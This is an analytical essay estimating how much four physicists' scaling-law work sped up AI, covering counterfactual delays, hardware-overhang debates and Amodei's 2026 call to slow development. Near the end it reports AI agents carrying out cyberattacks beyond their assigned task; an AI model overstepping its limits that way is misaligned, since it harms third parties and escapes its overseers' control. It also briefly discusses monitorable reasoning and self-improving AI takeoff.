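Baidu's work clearly influenced OpenAI's. Like Amodei, Rewon Child worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to OpenAI, and the 2017 study tested a network similar to one he had helped develop. At OpenAI, he helped write the Transformer code for the 2020 paper. Heewoo Jun, who co-wrote the 2017 study, later joined OpenAI and worked on its scaling laws for images and video. Kaplan and colleagues cited Baidu's two scaling papers as perhaps the closest to their own.

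People from the same group went to work for OpenAI's rivals. Mostofa Patwary, who had also co-written the 2017 study, wrote the Megatron paper with five others, three of whom had worked on Deep Speech 2. Two more of the study's authors, Narang and Yanqi Zhou, were among the nine people who wrote the T5 paper. In March 2019 Diamos gave a talk at Nvidia's annual conference, *Reaching Beyond Human Accuracy with AI Datacenters*, on why deep learning improves predictably with more data and faster computers.

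The builders of Megatron and T5 therefore included people who had helped to measure a scaling law. Yet Megatron had only 8 billion parameters and T5 had 11 billion. Knowing that the error falls predictably was not enough to produce a GPT-3, perhaps because they lacked the authority or money to go further, or because the Baidu curves did not persuade them or their managers to try.

OpenAI influenced the rival models too. Google gave the smaller version of BERT the same number of parameters as GPT-1 so it could compare them. Nvidia based its 8.3-billion-parameter model on GPT-2, and Microsoft used Nvidia's software to split Turing-NLG across chips. Amodei's team had helped to enlarge GPT-2. Nvidia and Microsoft would otherwise have had a smaller model to beat, so the growth of their models in 2019 and 2020 is not reliable evidence of what would have happened without the physicists.

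Rosenfeld's group is better evidence that someone else would have found the laws. Its members had no known connection with Amodei's circle, and they finished before OpenAI published. But they built on Baidu's work, so the argument still depends on Baidu having measured its curves without Amodei.

### What happens when a scientist is missing

Sociologists have long argued that most discoveries do not depend on any one person. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that a discovery becomes likely once a society has enough able people and the knowledge the discovery builds on.

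In 1961 Robert Merton went further, arguing that many apparently unique discoveries would also have had several discoverers if the first publication had not led the others to stop. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiple discoveries, 179 of them with two discoverers and the rest with three or more. The physicist Lord Kelvin shared at least 32 discoveries with a total of 30 other scientists, and Merton concluded that a genius does the work of many people, each of whom could have done part of it.

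The power laws fit this pattern well. Neural networks, large collections of text and fast chips were all available by 2017, and people were already using them to measure the same kind of curve. The record may understate how many others were close because, as Merton's point about publication suggests, anyone planning a similar study in 2020 had less reason to finish it. But his examples are weaker evidence about GPT-3, because several people can discover the same curve cheaply, whereas building the model took a company's money and thousands of chips. Lists of this kind also leave out ideas that nobody had at the time, so they cannot show how often a missing scientist delays a discovery.

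Economists have tried to measure directly what is lost when a leading scientist dies. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang studied the deaths of 112 leading life scientists. The scientists' collaborators afterwards published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for journal quality, and their output did not recover. In 2019 Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 leading life scientists who had died early. Collaborators published much less in those fields after the deaths, but other researchers published about 8% more than in comparable fields. Many of these other researchers were newcomers, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

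Those results suggest that a field can replace a leader even when the leader's own team cannot. Without the four physicists, OpenAI might therefore have lost a good deal while researchers elsewhere filled some of the gap. But the comparison has an important weakness. Outsiders moved in partly because an established scientist no longer dominated the subject, whereas Kaplan and McCandlish were newcomers to machine learning, so their absence would not have removed a barrier to others.

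Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of the Nazi government's dismissal of Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars after it took power in 1933. Those dismissed included about 18% of Germany's mathematics professors. In a 2012 study of physicists, chemists and mathematicians, Waldinger found no sign that the colleagues who stayed became less productive. But in 2016 he reported that losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and that the loss lasted for decades, partly because the department later hired weaker people. Wartime bombing that destroyed 10% of a department's buildings had about a quarter of that effect, and departments recovered from it.

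Losing a few physicists from one laboratory is more like the dismissals than like an early death, which suggests that OpenAI's research might have been weaker for a long time without them. But university science in the 1930s needed far less equipment than a large language model does, so comparing people with buildings probably understates how much chips mattered at OpenAI.

Waldinger's figures also cover only German departments, and many of the dismissed scholars continued their work abroad. In 2014, he, Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American inventors' patents rose by about 31% in the fields of chemistry that émigrés from Germany had joined. If the physicists had entered AI but never worked together at OpenAI, they could have had a similar effect at Google or another employer.

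## How long the delay might have been

The published guesses are about how long the delay would have been without OpenAI, without Anthropic, or without AI safety researchers as a group. None is about the absence of the four physicists alone. Some are about a delay to ChatGPT and others about a delay to artificial general intelligence (AGI), so a guess of several years and a guess of a few months can both be right.

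| Who is missing | What comes later | Size of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A product like ChatGPT | At least a few years |
| OpenAI | Giant language models | Indefinite |
| AI safety researchers | AI progress in general | 24 to 48 months at most |
| Anthropic | AGI | 3 to 5 months |

These are all guesses without calculations, but the arguments for them show what an estimate has to include.

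### Without OpenAI

A critic of Anthropic, who holds Amodei's group responsible for much of the speed-up, guesses that the delay would have been "at least a few years". In 2019 OpenAI was losing money on some of the industry's most sought-after researchers and had several projects with no prospect of profit. The critic argues that without the enlarged GPT-2, which helped win over Bill Gates, OpenAI might have lost Microsoft's investment and run out of computing power before it had anything like ChatGPT. The critic adds that Google avoided training on copyrighted text and that nobody else was using library-sized collections.

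The argument about Microsoft fits Hao's account, but the company's other executives already wanted to invest, so a weaker demonstration might not have stopped the deal. The argument about Google is at least overstated. Google trained T5 in 2019 on about a trillion tokens, mostly from ordinary web pages, and much of that text must have been copyrighted.

Hao goes further than the critic. In a passage of *Empire of AI* that Richard Ngo quotes in *What just happened?*, she calls everything OpenAI did "the opposite of inevitable". She argues that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers, its unusual ideology and Altman's talent for raising money, could have built such expensive models and started the race to build them. If so, the delay could have lasted indefinitely, because other companies would have kept building modest models until someone like Altman came along.

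Ngo replies that Hao does not take Moore's law seriously enough. If computing keeps getting cheaper, a model that needs an exceptional fundraiser in 2020 will eventually fit an ordinary research budget. He gives no figures, but two measured trends make it possible to test his reply:

- Chips: in 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, examined 470 graphics chips released since 2006. They found that the computing speed a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years.
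- Training methods: in 2024 Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months since 2012. Their data allowed anything from 5 to 14 months.

Suppose no company had ever been willing to use more than 30 chips on a language model, roughly what researchers in 2019 considered a large number. Thirty V100s running at a quarter of their top speed would take nearly eleven years to train GPT-3. To finish in three months, training would have to become about 43 times faster, which would take about 13 or 14 years of progress in chips alone, or about three years with better training methods as well.

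So Ngo is right that others would eventually have built giant models without OpenAI, but Moore's law is the weaker part of the answer. Most of the fall in cost comes from better methods, which researchers find faster when many of them work on language models. Chip prices also depend partly on demand, and the boom after ChatGPT gave Nvidia more reason to invest. That would matter little in the first few years of a delay, since Nvidia announced the V100's successor in May 2020, the month OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper.

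### Without the safety researchers

One commenter on *What just happened?* guessed that AI safety researchers had brought progress forward by two to four years at most. The commenter argued that organisations with no connection to them had been enlarging neural networks since 2012, and that more computing power can make up for a lack of insight. Another commenter said that Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and many university researchers would have continued without the safety researchers, though more slowly and with less focus.

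In an earlier forum debate, one participant thought the speed-up was around five years on average, while another gave a 3% chance that it exceeded ten years. A third noted that spending by video game players would have funded powerful graphics chips anyway. As those chips became cheaper, more people could have experimented with large models, until one of them got a result good enough to convince an investor.

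The evidence that others were already scaling is strong for neural networks in general but weaker for language models, because Nvidia and Microsoft were partly responding to GPT-2, which Amodei's team had helped to enlarge. Google's Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters described in January 2020, is better evidence. David Patterson and colleagues at Google later calculated that training it took 1.1 × 10²³ operations, more than a third of the figure for GPT-3. Google was therefore already willing to use that much computing power on a language model, but it used it to train a fairly small model for a long time.

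In a 2026 forum exchange, one participant argued that safety researchers had done a fairly small part of all the work that made AI more capable, but a much larger part of the work by people who took AGI seriously. The participant thought this was why safety researchers ended up helping to create the leading companies. Because many other researchers now take AGI seriously, the participant expected an additional safety researcher to speed up progress much less than before.

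The person replying argued that helping to create those companies should count as work on capabilities, which would make the safety researchers' share of the past decade's total very large. The same person doubted that the newer believers were equivalent to the earlier ones, saying that many had started talking about AGI because it had become socially acceptable, and that people who follow fashion are less likely to see what comes next.

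The size of the share has a large effect on the delay. Suppose a group did a fraction f of the work over T years, and everyone else would have continued at the same pace without it. The others would need T/(1 − f) years to do all the work, so the delay is

f × T / (1 − f)

If physicists contributed 10% of the progress made over ten years, their absence would have caused a delay of 13 months. A share of 30% gives a delay of more than four years, and a share of 50% gives ten years. This calculation probably overestimates the delay because it assumes that nobody would have replaced them. But it explains how two people with similar accounts of the past decade can reach very different guesses.

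### Without Anthropic

All four physicists joined Anthropic, so its effect is part of theirs, though it came later. In a forum debate in 2023, one commenter guessed that Anthropic's existence over the previous nine months had brought AGI 3 to 5 months closer. Hardly anyone else had released a model close to OpenAI's best. The commenter argued that OpenAI could have waited longer to release ChatGPT and then GPT-4 if it hadn't had Anthropic as a competitor. Anthropic had also just released a version of Claude that could read about 100,000 tokens at once, and the commenter expected OpenAI to feel pressure to answer with something impressive.

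The opposing debater objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring AGI forward by the same amount. The main laboratories already had plenty of money and would have continued their research at full speed between ChatGPT and GPT-4. Investment also depends on what the models can do and how much they earn, which an earlier release does not change.

The commenter answered that 3 to 5 months was more likely to be too low, because an early release attracts money and talent, which speed up the next advance. The other person replied that such releases would almost certainly have happened before AGI anyway, so making each one three months earlier makes the whole sequence only three months earlier in total. This reply is convincing if each step takes a fixed time after the previous one, but less so if early money pays for chip factories, which take years to build.

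### Can anyone judge?

Ngo doubts that anyone can judge such questions reliably. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because he does not trust himself to reason about consequences on that scale. The past could have gone in so many ways that people can usually find one in which their work did no harm. He thinks researchers at AI companies often did this by saying that someone else would build a system if they did not. By 2022, that other person was often likely to be another researcher who worried about AI and made the same excuse.

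He proposes assuming that arguments that depend on such hard questions are rationalisation unless the person making them has shown unusual integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One commenter replied that anyone who wants to discredit a group for the harm it did needs to know how large the harm was. The commenter agreed that people often rationalise, but still preferred that they honestly try to work out what would have happened.

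Ngo makes such a judgement himself in his answer to Hao, but his warning is still useful because it shows that these judgements depend heavily on who is removed from the imagined history. Without the four physicists, Geoffrey Irving could still have argued for language models at DeepMind. But if everyone who reasoned as they did had stayed away, DeepMind would have lost Irving too. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a response to Ngo, takes up the larger question and considers what safety researchers could have done instead of advancing AI's capabilities.

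An estimate for the four alone can at least have explicit assumptions, which readers who disagree can change. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is cited.

### How soon someone else would have found the law

Part of the law would have been known without OpenAI, because Rosenfeld and colleagues published a joint law for model size and data four months before OpenAI did. The field still lacked a law for compute, measured on Transformers over a wide enough range to justify training a much larger model.

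Suppose that each group able to find this law has a constant chance of doing so on any given day. A group with a rate of 0.25 a year then has a 22% chance of finding it within a year. If the groups work independently, their rates add up to a combined rate, h. The chance that nobody has found the law after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up that chance over all future time gives the average wait:

mean delay = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ht) dt = 1/h

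Three groups with a rate of 0.25 each have a combined rate of 0.75, so the mean delay is 1.33 years, or 16 months. The median is 11 months, because a few very long delays raise the mean.

| Groups still looking | Combined rate, h | Mean delay | Chance of waiting over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, at 0.5 a year each | 2.5 | 5 months | Under 0.1% |
| Three, at 0.25 a year each | 0.75 | 16 months | 11% |
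| Two, at 0.1 a year each | 0.2 | 5 years | 55% |

The historical record provides a weak check on these rates. In the 25 months between Baidu's 2017 study and OpenAI's paper, no outside group is known to have published a law of this kind for compute. At a combined rate of 2.5, the chance of such a long gap would have been about 0.5%, so that rate looks too high for the period. The chance would have been 21% at a rate of 0.75 and 66% at 0.2. However, GPT-2 appeared only in the last year of those 25 months and gave researchers a new reason to study large language models, so the rate was probably higher in 2020 than in 2018.

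The formula also assumes that the groups are independent, but several of them included people from Baidu, and all were affected by the same fashions. Suppose there is an even chance that the field finds the question interesting. Each of the three groups has a rate of 0.45 if it does and 0.05 if it does not, so the average rate is still 0.25. But the mean delay is nine months in the first case and six years and eight months in the second, which averages to 3.7 years. Connections between the groups can therefore almost triple the mean delay without changing any group's average rate.

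### How soon someone else would have paid for the model

Finding the law is much easier than acting on it. One commenter on *What just happened?* said that having an idea is probably a small part of the difficulty of advancing AI.

Suppose a rival is willing to pay only 1/s of what GPT-3 cost, and that the cost of training such a model falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is 1/r^t of the original. The rival starts when r^t = s, which gives

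delay = ln(s) / ln(r)

If s is 10 and r is 2.5, the cost falls to 40% of the original after one year and 16% after two. It reaches 10% after 2.5 years.

There is some evidence for the values of both s and r. GPT-3 took nearly ten times as much compute as T5, so 10 is a reasonable value of s for a company that goes no further than its ordinary language models. Meena suggests a value of about 3 for Google. For r, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend in chip prices gives 1.3 by itself, or 3.7 when combined with Ho and colleagues' trend in training methods.

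In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Combined with cheaper chips, this older measurement makes r about 2.2. The illustrative value of 2.5 lies between that and the newer estimate.

| Yearly fall in cost, r | s = 3 | s = 10 | s = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (chips only) | 4.0 years | 8.3 years | 12.3 years |
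| 2.2 (chips and image-classifier methods) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 2.5 (illustration) | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 3.7 (chips and language-model methods) | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

These delays could have been shorter, because a rival did not have to copy GPT-3's mistake of using too little text for the model's size. According to DeepMind's original formula, a better balance of text and model size reaches the same loss with about 45% of the compute. This reduces s from 10 to 4.5 and, at r = 2.5, shortens the delay from 2.5 years to 1.6.

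Research budgets also grow. If a rival becomes willing to spend 1.5 times as much each year, the delay becomes ln(s)/ln(1.5 × r), or 1.7 years for s = 10 and r = 2.5. Someone could argue for a longer delay because budgets grew quickly as a result of the success of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and because better methods came partly from the people this hypothetical removes.

The formula's main weakness is that it treats money as the obstacle. Training GPT-3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $1.50 an hour. That figure leaves out staff, failed runs and the difficulty of getting 10,000 chips to work together. But Google's parent company took in more than $4 million every half hour in 2019. Google could have afforded GPT-3, but nobody there had convinced its leaders that it was worth building.

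So s mostly measures belief. As costs fall, a company gradually needs less belief to build such a model, but one good demonstration or a persuasive new employee could convince it in a month. The formula therefore overstates the delay if such a person was likely to appear, and understates it if executives saw no use for the model and would not have built it even at a tenth of the price.

### Why the two delays do not simply add

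Adding 16 months for the law to 2.5 years for the decision gives 3.8 years. That is too long, because training gets cheaper while researchers are still looking for the law. A rival that needs both has to wait only for whichever comes later. If c is the wait for the cost to fall, the mean delay is

c + e^(−hc)/h

The second term is the extra wait in cases where the cost has fallen far enough but nobody has found the law. With c = 2.5 and h = 0.75, it adds about two and a half months, for a total of 2.7 years.

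Even 2.7 years is too long if the law itself makes companies willing to spend more. Suppose a rival without the law will pay a tenth of GPT-3's cost, as with T5, but a rival that has seen the law will pay a third, as with Meena. At r = 2.5 the cost falls to a third after 1.2 years and to a tenth after 2.5 years. If someone has found the law by 1.2 years, the rival starts then. If the discovery comes between 1.2 and 2.5 years, the rival starts as soon as it hears of it. After 2.5 years, it starts without the law. Calling the shorter wait c₁ and the longer one c₂, the mean delay is

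c₁ + (e^(−hc₁) − e^(−hc₂))/h

which comes to 1.5 years, less than half the simple sum.

The evidence best fits the view that the measurements mattered because they let someone justify the expense of larger models sooner. Rivals increased model size without a published law for compute, but only in small steps.

### Under each version of absence

The table applies the last formula to the three versions of absence, splitting refusal to scale into two cases: the physicists publish the curves, or they don't. The inputs are again illustrative. The delay is in reaching a model of GPT-3's quality, not ChatGPT.

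| Version | Rate of finding the law, h | s without the law | s with the law | Mean delay, r = 2.5 | Mean delay, r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They never enter AI | 0.75 | 10 | 3 | 18 months | 48 months |
| They enter AI but work for other employers | 1.25 | 5 | 2 | 12 months | 30 months |
| They refuse to scale but publish the curves | Already found | – | 3 | 14 months | 48 months |
| They refuse to scale and withhold the curves | 1.5 | 10 | 3 | 16 months | 48 months |

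If costs fall slowly, the date of the discovery hardly matters, because someone will almost certainly have found the law before any rival is willing to pay for the model. The last column is therefore the same for three of the four cases. If only chips would have improved, who argued for spending the money matters more than who found the law.

Eighteen months may be too low if the four had never entered AI. Without Amodei, GPT-2 might have been smaller or later, and Nvidia and Microsoft would have had less to compete with. If rivals were therefore willing to spend only a third as much in each case, the mean delay at r = 2.5 would rise to 30 months. But OpenAI would still have had Sutskever, Radford and Brown, and could itself have been the rival that went ahead.

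The least certain figure in the table is for the case where the physicists work elsewhere. It is based on the assumption that they would have made the discovery more likely and their employers somewhat bolder. If Kaplan had followed Amodei to Google and its leaders had listened, the delay could have been zero or even negative, because Google already had the chips. But Google's leaders later turned down Jeff Dean, its own head of research, when he proposed training one giant model. Two newcomers from physics would probably not have persuaded them either, and the delay would then have been about as long as if the physicists had never entered AI.

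If the physicists inside OpenAI had refused, the leadership might have overruled them. One commenter on *What just happened?* listed six of the company's internal battles, including Amodei's departure and the failed attempt to dismiss Altman, and judged that the people concerned about safety had won only two. If the leadership had gone ahead with Brown's engineers, the delay might have been only the few months needed to reorganise the team.

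The few researchers who kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting set a small precedent for withholding a result. One of them, who had urged colleagues at the open research group EleutherAI not to publicise the technique, commented on Ngo's essay that it was unclear whether this had made any difference. Anyone with access to a good language model could discover the technique in an afternoon. Measuring the scaling curves took many training runs, so silence about them might have lasted longer, but Baidu's and Rosenfeld's papers were already public.

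## Whether a delay would have lasted

Without the four physicists, a model of GPT-3's quality might have arrived about 18 months later, but later systems would not necessarily have been delayed as long. Chips get cheaper, so a laboratory that starts late can move faster and may catch up. But each successful model helps fund the next, so a late starter may stay behind. Some people at OpenAI used the argument about cheaper chips to justify scaling up early, and their critics rely on the argument about funding.

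### The overhang argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson discussed hardware overhangs as early as 2008, when they debated how suddenly AI would improve. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, the idea was then only a background consideration. Later, people used it as a reason to make rapid progress right away.

Suppose nobody tries a very large language model until 2022. Demand from games and cloud services has kept chips improving, so by the trend in chip prices a dollar buys about 1.7 times as much computing as in 2020. Companies are also spending far less on such models than they could afford. Once the first one works, a rich company can raise its spending a hundredfold without waiting for new factories. It then goes through stages in months that actually took years. Most of the delay disappears, and everyone else has less time to respond to each stage.

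*What just happened?* quotes Paul Christiano making the argument about several kinds of unused potential. He compared the neglect of language-model agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, to "dry tinder". He argued that if these agents were weak only because few people had worked on them, investment would surge once they became valuable, and developers would make all the easy improvements at once. Investing earlier would therefore slow progress later. He similarly defended training on human feedback, arguing that without it people would underestimate AI for longer and then react more abruptly when they saw their mistake.

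Christiano also said he would much rather have AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. There is less room for a sudden jump when spending is already high. The largest companies could together raise the $100 billion needed for a hundredfold increase from $1 billion, but the same increase from $10 billion would take a trillion dollars.

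Christiano did not think this settled whether OpenAI had been right to move quickly. Looking back, he judged that the effect was real, and guessed that it outweighed all the direct work safety researchers would have done in the extra years if AI had been slower. But he thought the other harms of moving quickly were larger still, including that the safety community had less time to grow.

### The compounding argument

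Ngo's reply in *What just happened?* begins with what he calls the most basic model of progress, in which doing things earlier lets people do more later. An early AI model brings in revenue, which pays for a larger one. It also gives chip makers a reason to build factories and draws students and engineers into the field. Ngo points out that Christiano himself had argued that AI would gradually take over more of the work of improving AI. If so, the effects of pushing AI forward compound.

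AI already provides some of that help. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Writing code is only part of research, so research as a whole has not sped up as much. But if AI speeds up research at all, starting the chain later also delays that help.

Compounding does not by itself make a delay longer. If two people put the same sum into accounts with the same interest rate, one two years after the other, the difference between their balances grows every year, but the second saver always has what the first had two years earlier. Similarly, the gap in progress between a world that started on time and one that started two years late could keep growing while the delay stayed at two years.

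In a 2023 forum debate about OpenAI, one participant described two extreme cases. In one, the date AGI arrives depends only on the price of computing, so OpenAI can't change it, and early models merely give people more warning. In the other, progress depends on a series of ideas and demonstrations, so taking one step early brings all the later ones forward. The participant said neither case was realistic but thought the world was closer to the second.

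### A two-year delay in numbers

A hypothetical example, not a forecast, shows how much depends on which case is closer to the truth. Suppose a later system needs 20 doublings of useful computing beyond GPT-3, or about a millionfold increase. At two doublings a year, it arrives in May 2030, ten years after GPT-3. Now suppose GPT-3 comes two years late, in May 2022.

Some doublings happen regardless of when scaling starts. Chips, for example, get cheaper whether or not anyone trains a large language model. Other doublings come from the money and people that the first successes attract, so they begin only when scaling does. If there is one of each kind every year and scaling starts in May 2022 instead of May 2020, then by May 2031 the world has had 11 doublings of the first kind since May 2020 and nine of the second, for a total of 20. Without the delay, it would have had 20 by May 2030, so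 the later system is one year late.

| Case | Source of the doublings | Later system arrives | Time since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | Either | May 2030 | 10 years |
| Full catch-up | All follow the calendar | May 2030 | 8 years |
| Half catch-up | One of each kind a year | May 2031 | 9 years |
| Compounding | All follow the start of scaling | May 2032 | 10 years |

With full catch-up, ten years of progress happen in eight, so the average pace is 25% faster. With half catch-up, it is 11% faster, and with compounding, it is unchanged. A delay therefore makes change more abrupt only if the world at least partly catches up.

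If *a* doublings a year happen regardless of when scaling starts and *b* happen only after it starts, the share of the delay that lasts is *b*/(*a* + *b*). The trends used earlier to estimate the first delay give about 0.4 doublings a year from chip prices and 1.5 from better training methods. If methods improve only because people are already scaling language models, 79% of the delay lasts, or 19 months out of 24. If methods would have improved anyway, and only spending, which doubles once a year, depends on when scaling starts, 34% lasts, or about eight months.

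The truth about methods probably lies between these two cases. Google's researchers developed the Transformer before anyone had built a giant language model, but many more people worked on training methods after GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A late starter could also begin with a larger budget. In the compounding case, if it immediately spent four times as much, it would gain two doublings and recover one of its two lost years.

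Cheaper chips alone would not make up much of a delay. One commenter on *What just happened?*, who had once found the overhang argument extremely convincing, doubted that four extra years of Moore's law would have made later progress much faster. At the trend in chip prices, the same money buys about three times as much computing after four years. OpenAI's models grew by far more than that from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

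Developers would therefore have to catch up mostly by spending more, which would be easiest in the early years. The chip time for GPT-3 cost only a few million dollars, so a company that saw its value could soon afford a run a hundred times larger. Catching up this way becomes much harder when developers want more chips than factories can make. Another commenter thought that manufacturers had already reached this point, and that more investment would not produce chips any sooner. If so, the delay might shrink in the first few years, but whatever was left of it when chips ran short would mostly remain.

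### Ngo and Marks on the overhang

Ngo published his criticism in *What just happened?* in August 2026, when the boom in AI spending had made overhangs less abstract. He complained that people chose whichever part of AI progress they wanted to speed up and assumed that something else would limit progress later. But safety researchers had used overhang arguments to defend faster progress in methods, investment and public understanding, which left almost nothing to limit it.

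That left the supply of chips as the main constraint. Ngo thought that argument was weakening too, because the capital spending of five technology companies had overtaken global investment in oil and gas production. He added that Situational Awareness, an investment fund run by a former OpenAI safety researcher, had invested $400 million in relieving a bottleneck in chip production. Not everyone in the discussion counted the fund as part of the safety community.

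Sam Altman's behaviour made the argument look worse. Ngo remembers him saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help prevent a compute overhang. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the computing power available for a sudden jump. Ngo concluded that preventing an overhang had not been Altman's real motive. The argument may still be sound, but Altman's motives show how easily someone can use it to support a plan made for other reasons.

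Ngo's last objection concerned a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve the software of their successors so quickly that progress takes off without more chips. Ngo does not expect this, but he noted that several safety researchers, including Christiano, were taking it seriously. If it happens, a shortage of chips will not hold progress back, and work that people defended as a way to use up spare hardware will only have brought the danger closer.

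Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, agreed in the discussion below *What just happened?* that the overhang arguments looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect". He said Ngo's point about software showed this well. The concession carries some weight because he works for a company whose founders benefited from scaling early.

Another commenter defended the overhang argument against Ngo's criticism. On this commenter's reading, the argument was only that progress would be slower at each level of ability, leaving people more months with nearly dangerous systems, and not that AGI would arrive later. The commenter reasoned that even a software-driven takeoff runs on chips, so it should go more slowly in a world with fewer of them, but accepted that impressive models attract investment in hardware, which could cancel the benefit.

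A third person answered that the takeoff would now probably coincide with the steepest growth in hardware spending, within two or three years. If so, the effort to use up the overhang had come at almost the worst time. The disagreement is about whether the early start means that dangerous systems will arrive when there are fewer chips, because less time has passed, or more, because the early successes set off a boom. The boom since ChatGPT gives some reason to doubt that there will be fewer.

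Marks argued that language models are safer than other kinds of AI, not that scaling them early would smooth later progress. He wrote that current systems could do a great deal of damage but mostly refrain, though safeguards also help. They write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. They are also useful for tasks with no easily checked answer, including safety research. He thought all three advantages probably came in large part from building AI from language models.

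If Marks is right, even a temporary delay could have mattered, because another kind of AI might have come first. DeepMind's agents in virtual worlds, for example, might not have reasoned in readable English. But as far as Ngo knows, nothing came of Gaia, the huge virtual world DeepMind was building for them. With two more years, this approach probably still would not have overtaken language models, especially since Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were already building larger ones.

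Ngo also doubted that the advantages justified the original choice. He told Marks that much had gone better than people expected, but he put most of this down to luck. In the essay, he argued that language models had been a crucial missing step towards more capable AI, so developing them sooner sped up the whole field. He also found it odd that people who feared reinforcement learning had then helped to pioneer its use on language models. Marks, who replied to a different part of the criticism, was an employee of a company that builds such models, so his defence deserves more caution than his concession. Even if language models are safer than the alternatives, they could still have been developed too early.

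### A different world, not just a later one

The comparison so far assumes that a late start changes only dates and speeds. In 2025 one writer objected that a world without founders who worried about risk would differ in other ways too. The writer imagined a history in which Yudkowsky never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, to Demis Hassabis or to Altman, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

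In this history, cloud companies quietly release the first very large language models in 2021 as business software called "Language Parroting Systems", and nobody describes them as steps towards general intelligence. In 2025, roughly three years late, the largest models use about as much compute as GPT-3.5. Models the size of GPT-4 follow in 2026, but better chips mean they cost a few million dollars to train instead of a hundred million or more. By 2028 AI has caught up with a forecast that assumed fast progress in the real world, and it runs much of the world's infrastructure. Companies have treated its failures as faults to patch, and they start treating safety as urgent only when it is probably too late.

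The story is an extreme version of the overhang argument, in which a three-year delay disappears within about three years. But this depends on a convenient event during the pandemic, when the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, licenses its technology to several manufacturers. Chip production can then grow much faster than it did in reality, even though demand from AI arrives later. Without that event, companies would have had to wait for more machines and factories. The author admits that the story is not evidence.

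One critic thought a world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have looked much like the real one in 2025, perhaps six months to a year behind and with less attention to catastrophe. Philosophy courses already covered thinking machines, films and novels had made robot takeovers familiar, and writers such as Kurzweil had predicted when computers would match people. The critic thought Yudkowsky had introduced founders to investors and sped up progress slightly, but that others would have formed similar companies without him.

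The author replied that this treats the path of technology as fixed. Solar power, for instance, was neglected for decades when it attracted little excitement or money. Microsoft and Facebook might not have concentrated on language models if they had led the field. The author also argued that the laboratories whose founders worried about risk have behaved very differently from the others, so without those founders the industry would be much less concerned about safety.

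Another critic imagined how events might have returned to something like their actual course. A company selling chatbot companions might rediscover large language models, some users might come to harm, and politicians might then ask how to give machines human values. The critic then doubted this, because Meta had done little about problems with its own chatbots. After a visible failure, a company can fix one product without anyone studying the general problem.

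The imagined history removes far more than four physicists. Without Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Amodei, the field would still have had Christiano, Irving, Leike and Legg, who all took the danger seriously. OpenAI and DeepMind would still have existed. Anthropic probably would not, at least in its present form, and OpenAI's safety team might have been smaller. So the imagined history is better evidence that a delay could have side effects than that nobody would have worried about AI without these four.

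### Amodei's call to slow down

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His two reasons were that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and that OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (summarised in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

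His first proposal was that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He also wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian countries. He did not ask for a halt, but according to The Indian Express, he believed that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, provided researchers used it well.

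The physicists' absence might have delayed GPT-3 by about as long as the delay Amodei wants now, a year or two, but the time would not have had the same value. Amodei wants it now because researchers can learn from studying powerful models, which they did not have in 2020. A participant in the 2023 debate made a similar case, arguing that most safety research from before large language models had produced nothing useful, so delaying the models would have gained little useful time. The other side answered that having language models earlier helps only if it lengthens the period between the first useful models and AGI. If AGI would follow them by about the same number of years either way, bringing both forward gains nothing.

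A commenter on *What just happened?* went further, arguing that companies will work on obvious safety problems whenever they appear, and will have about as long to do so whether the models come early or late. The commenter said a delay would add years before then, when a few people could work on harder problems that companies have no commercial reason to solve. Another commenter objected that a problem obvious enough for a company to fix may not be obvious enough to make the whole world pause.

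Amodei's call is therefore not an admission that scaling early was a mistake. He dates his change of mind to recent months and describes Anthropic's earlier course as a "middle way" between leaving AI to others and building it recklessly. Someone could consistently want fast progress in 2019, when models were weak, and slow progress in 2026. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about AI risk since 2009, argues more generally, in a remark that Ngo quotes, that a pause achieves more when it comes later and that an early one may make people less willing to stop again.

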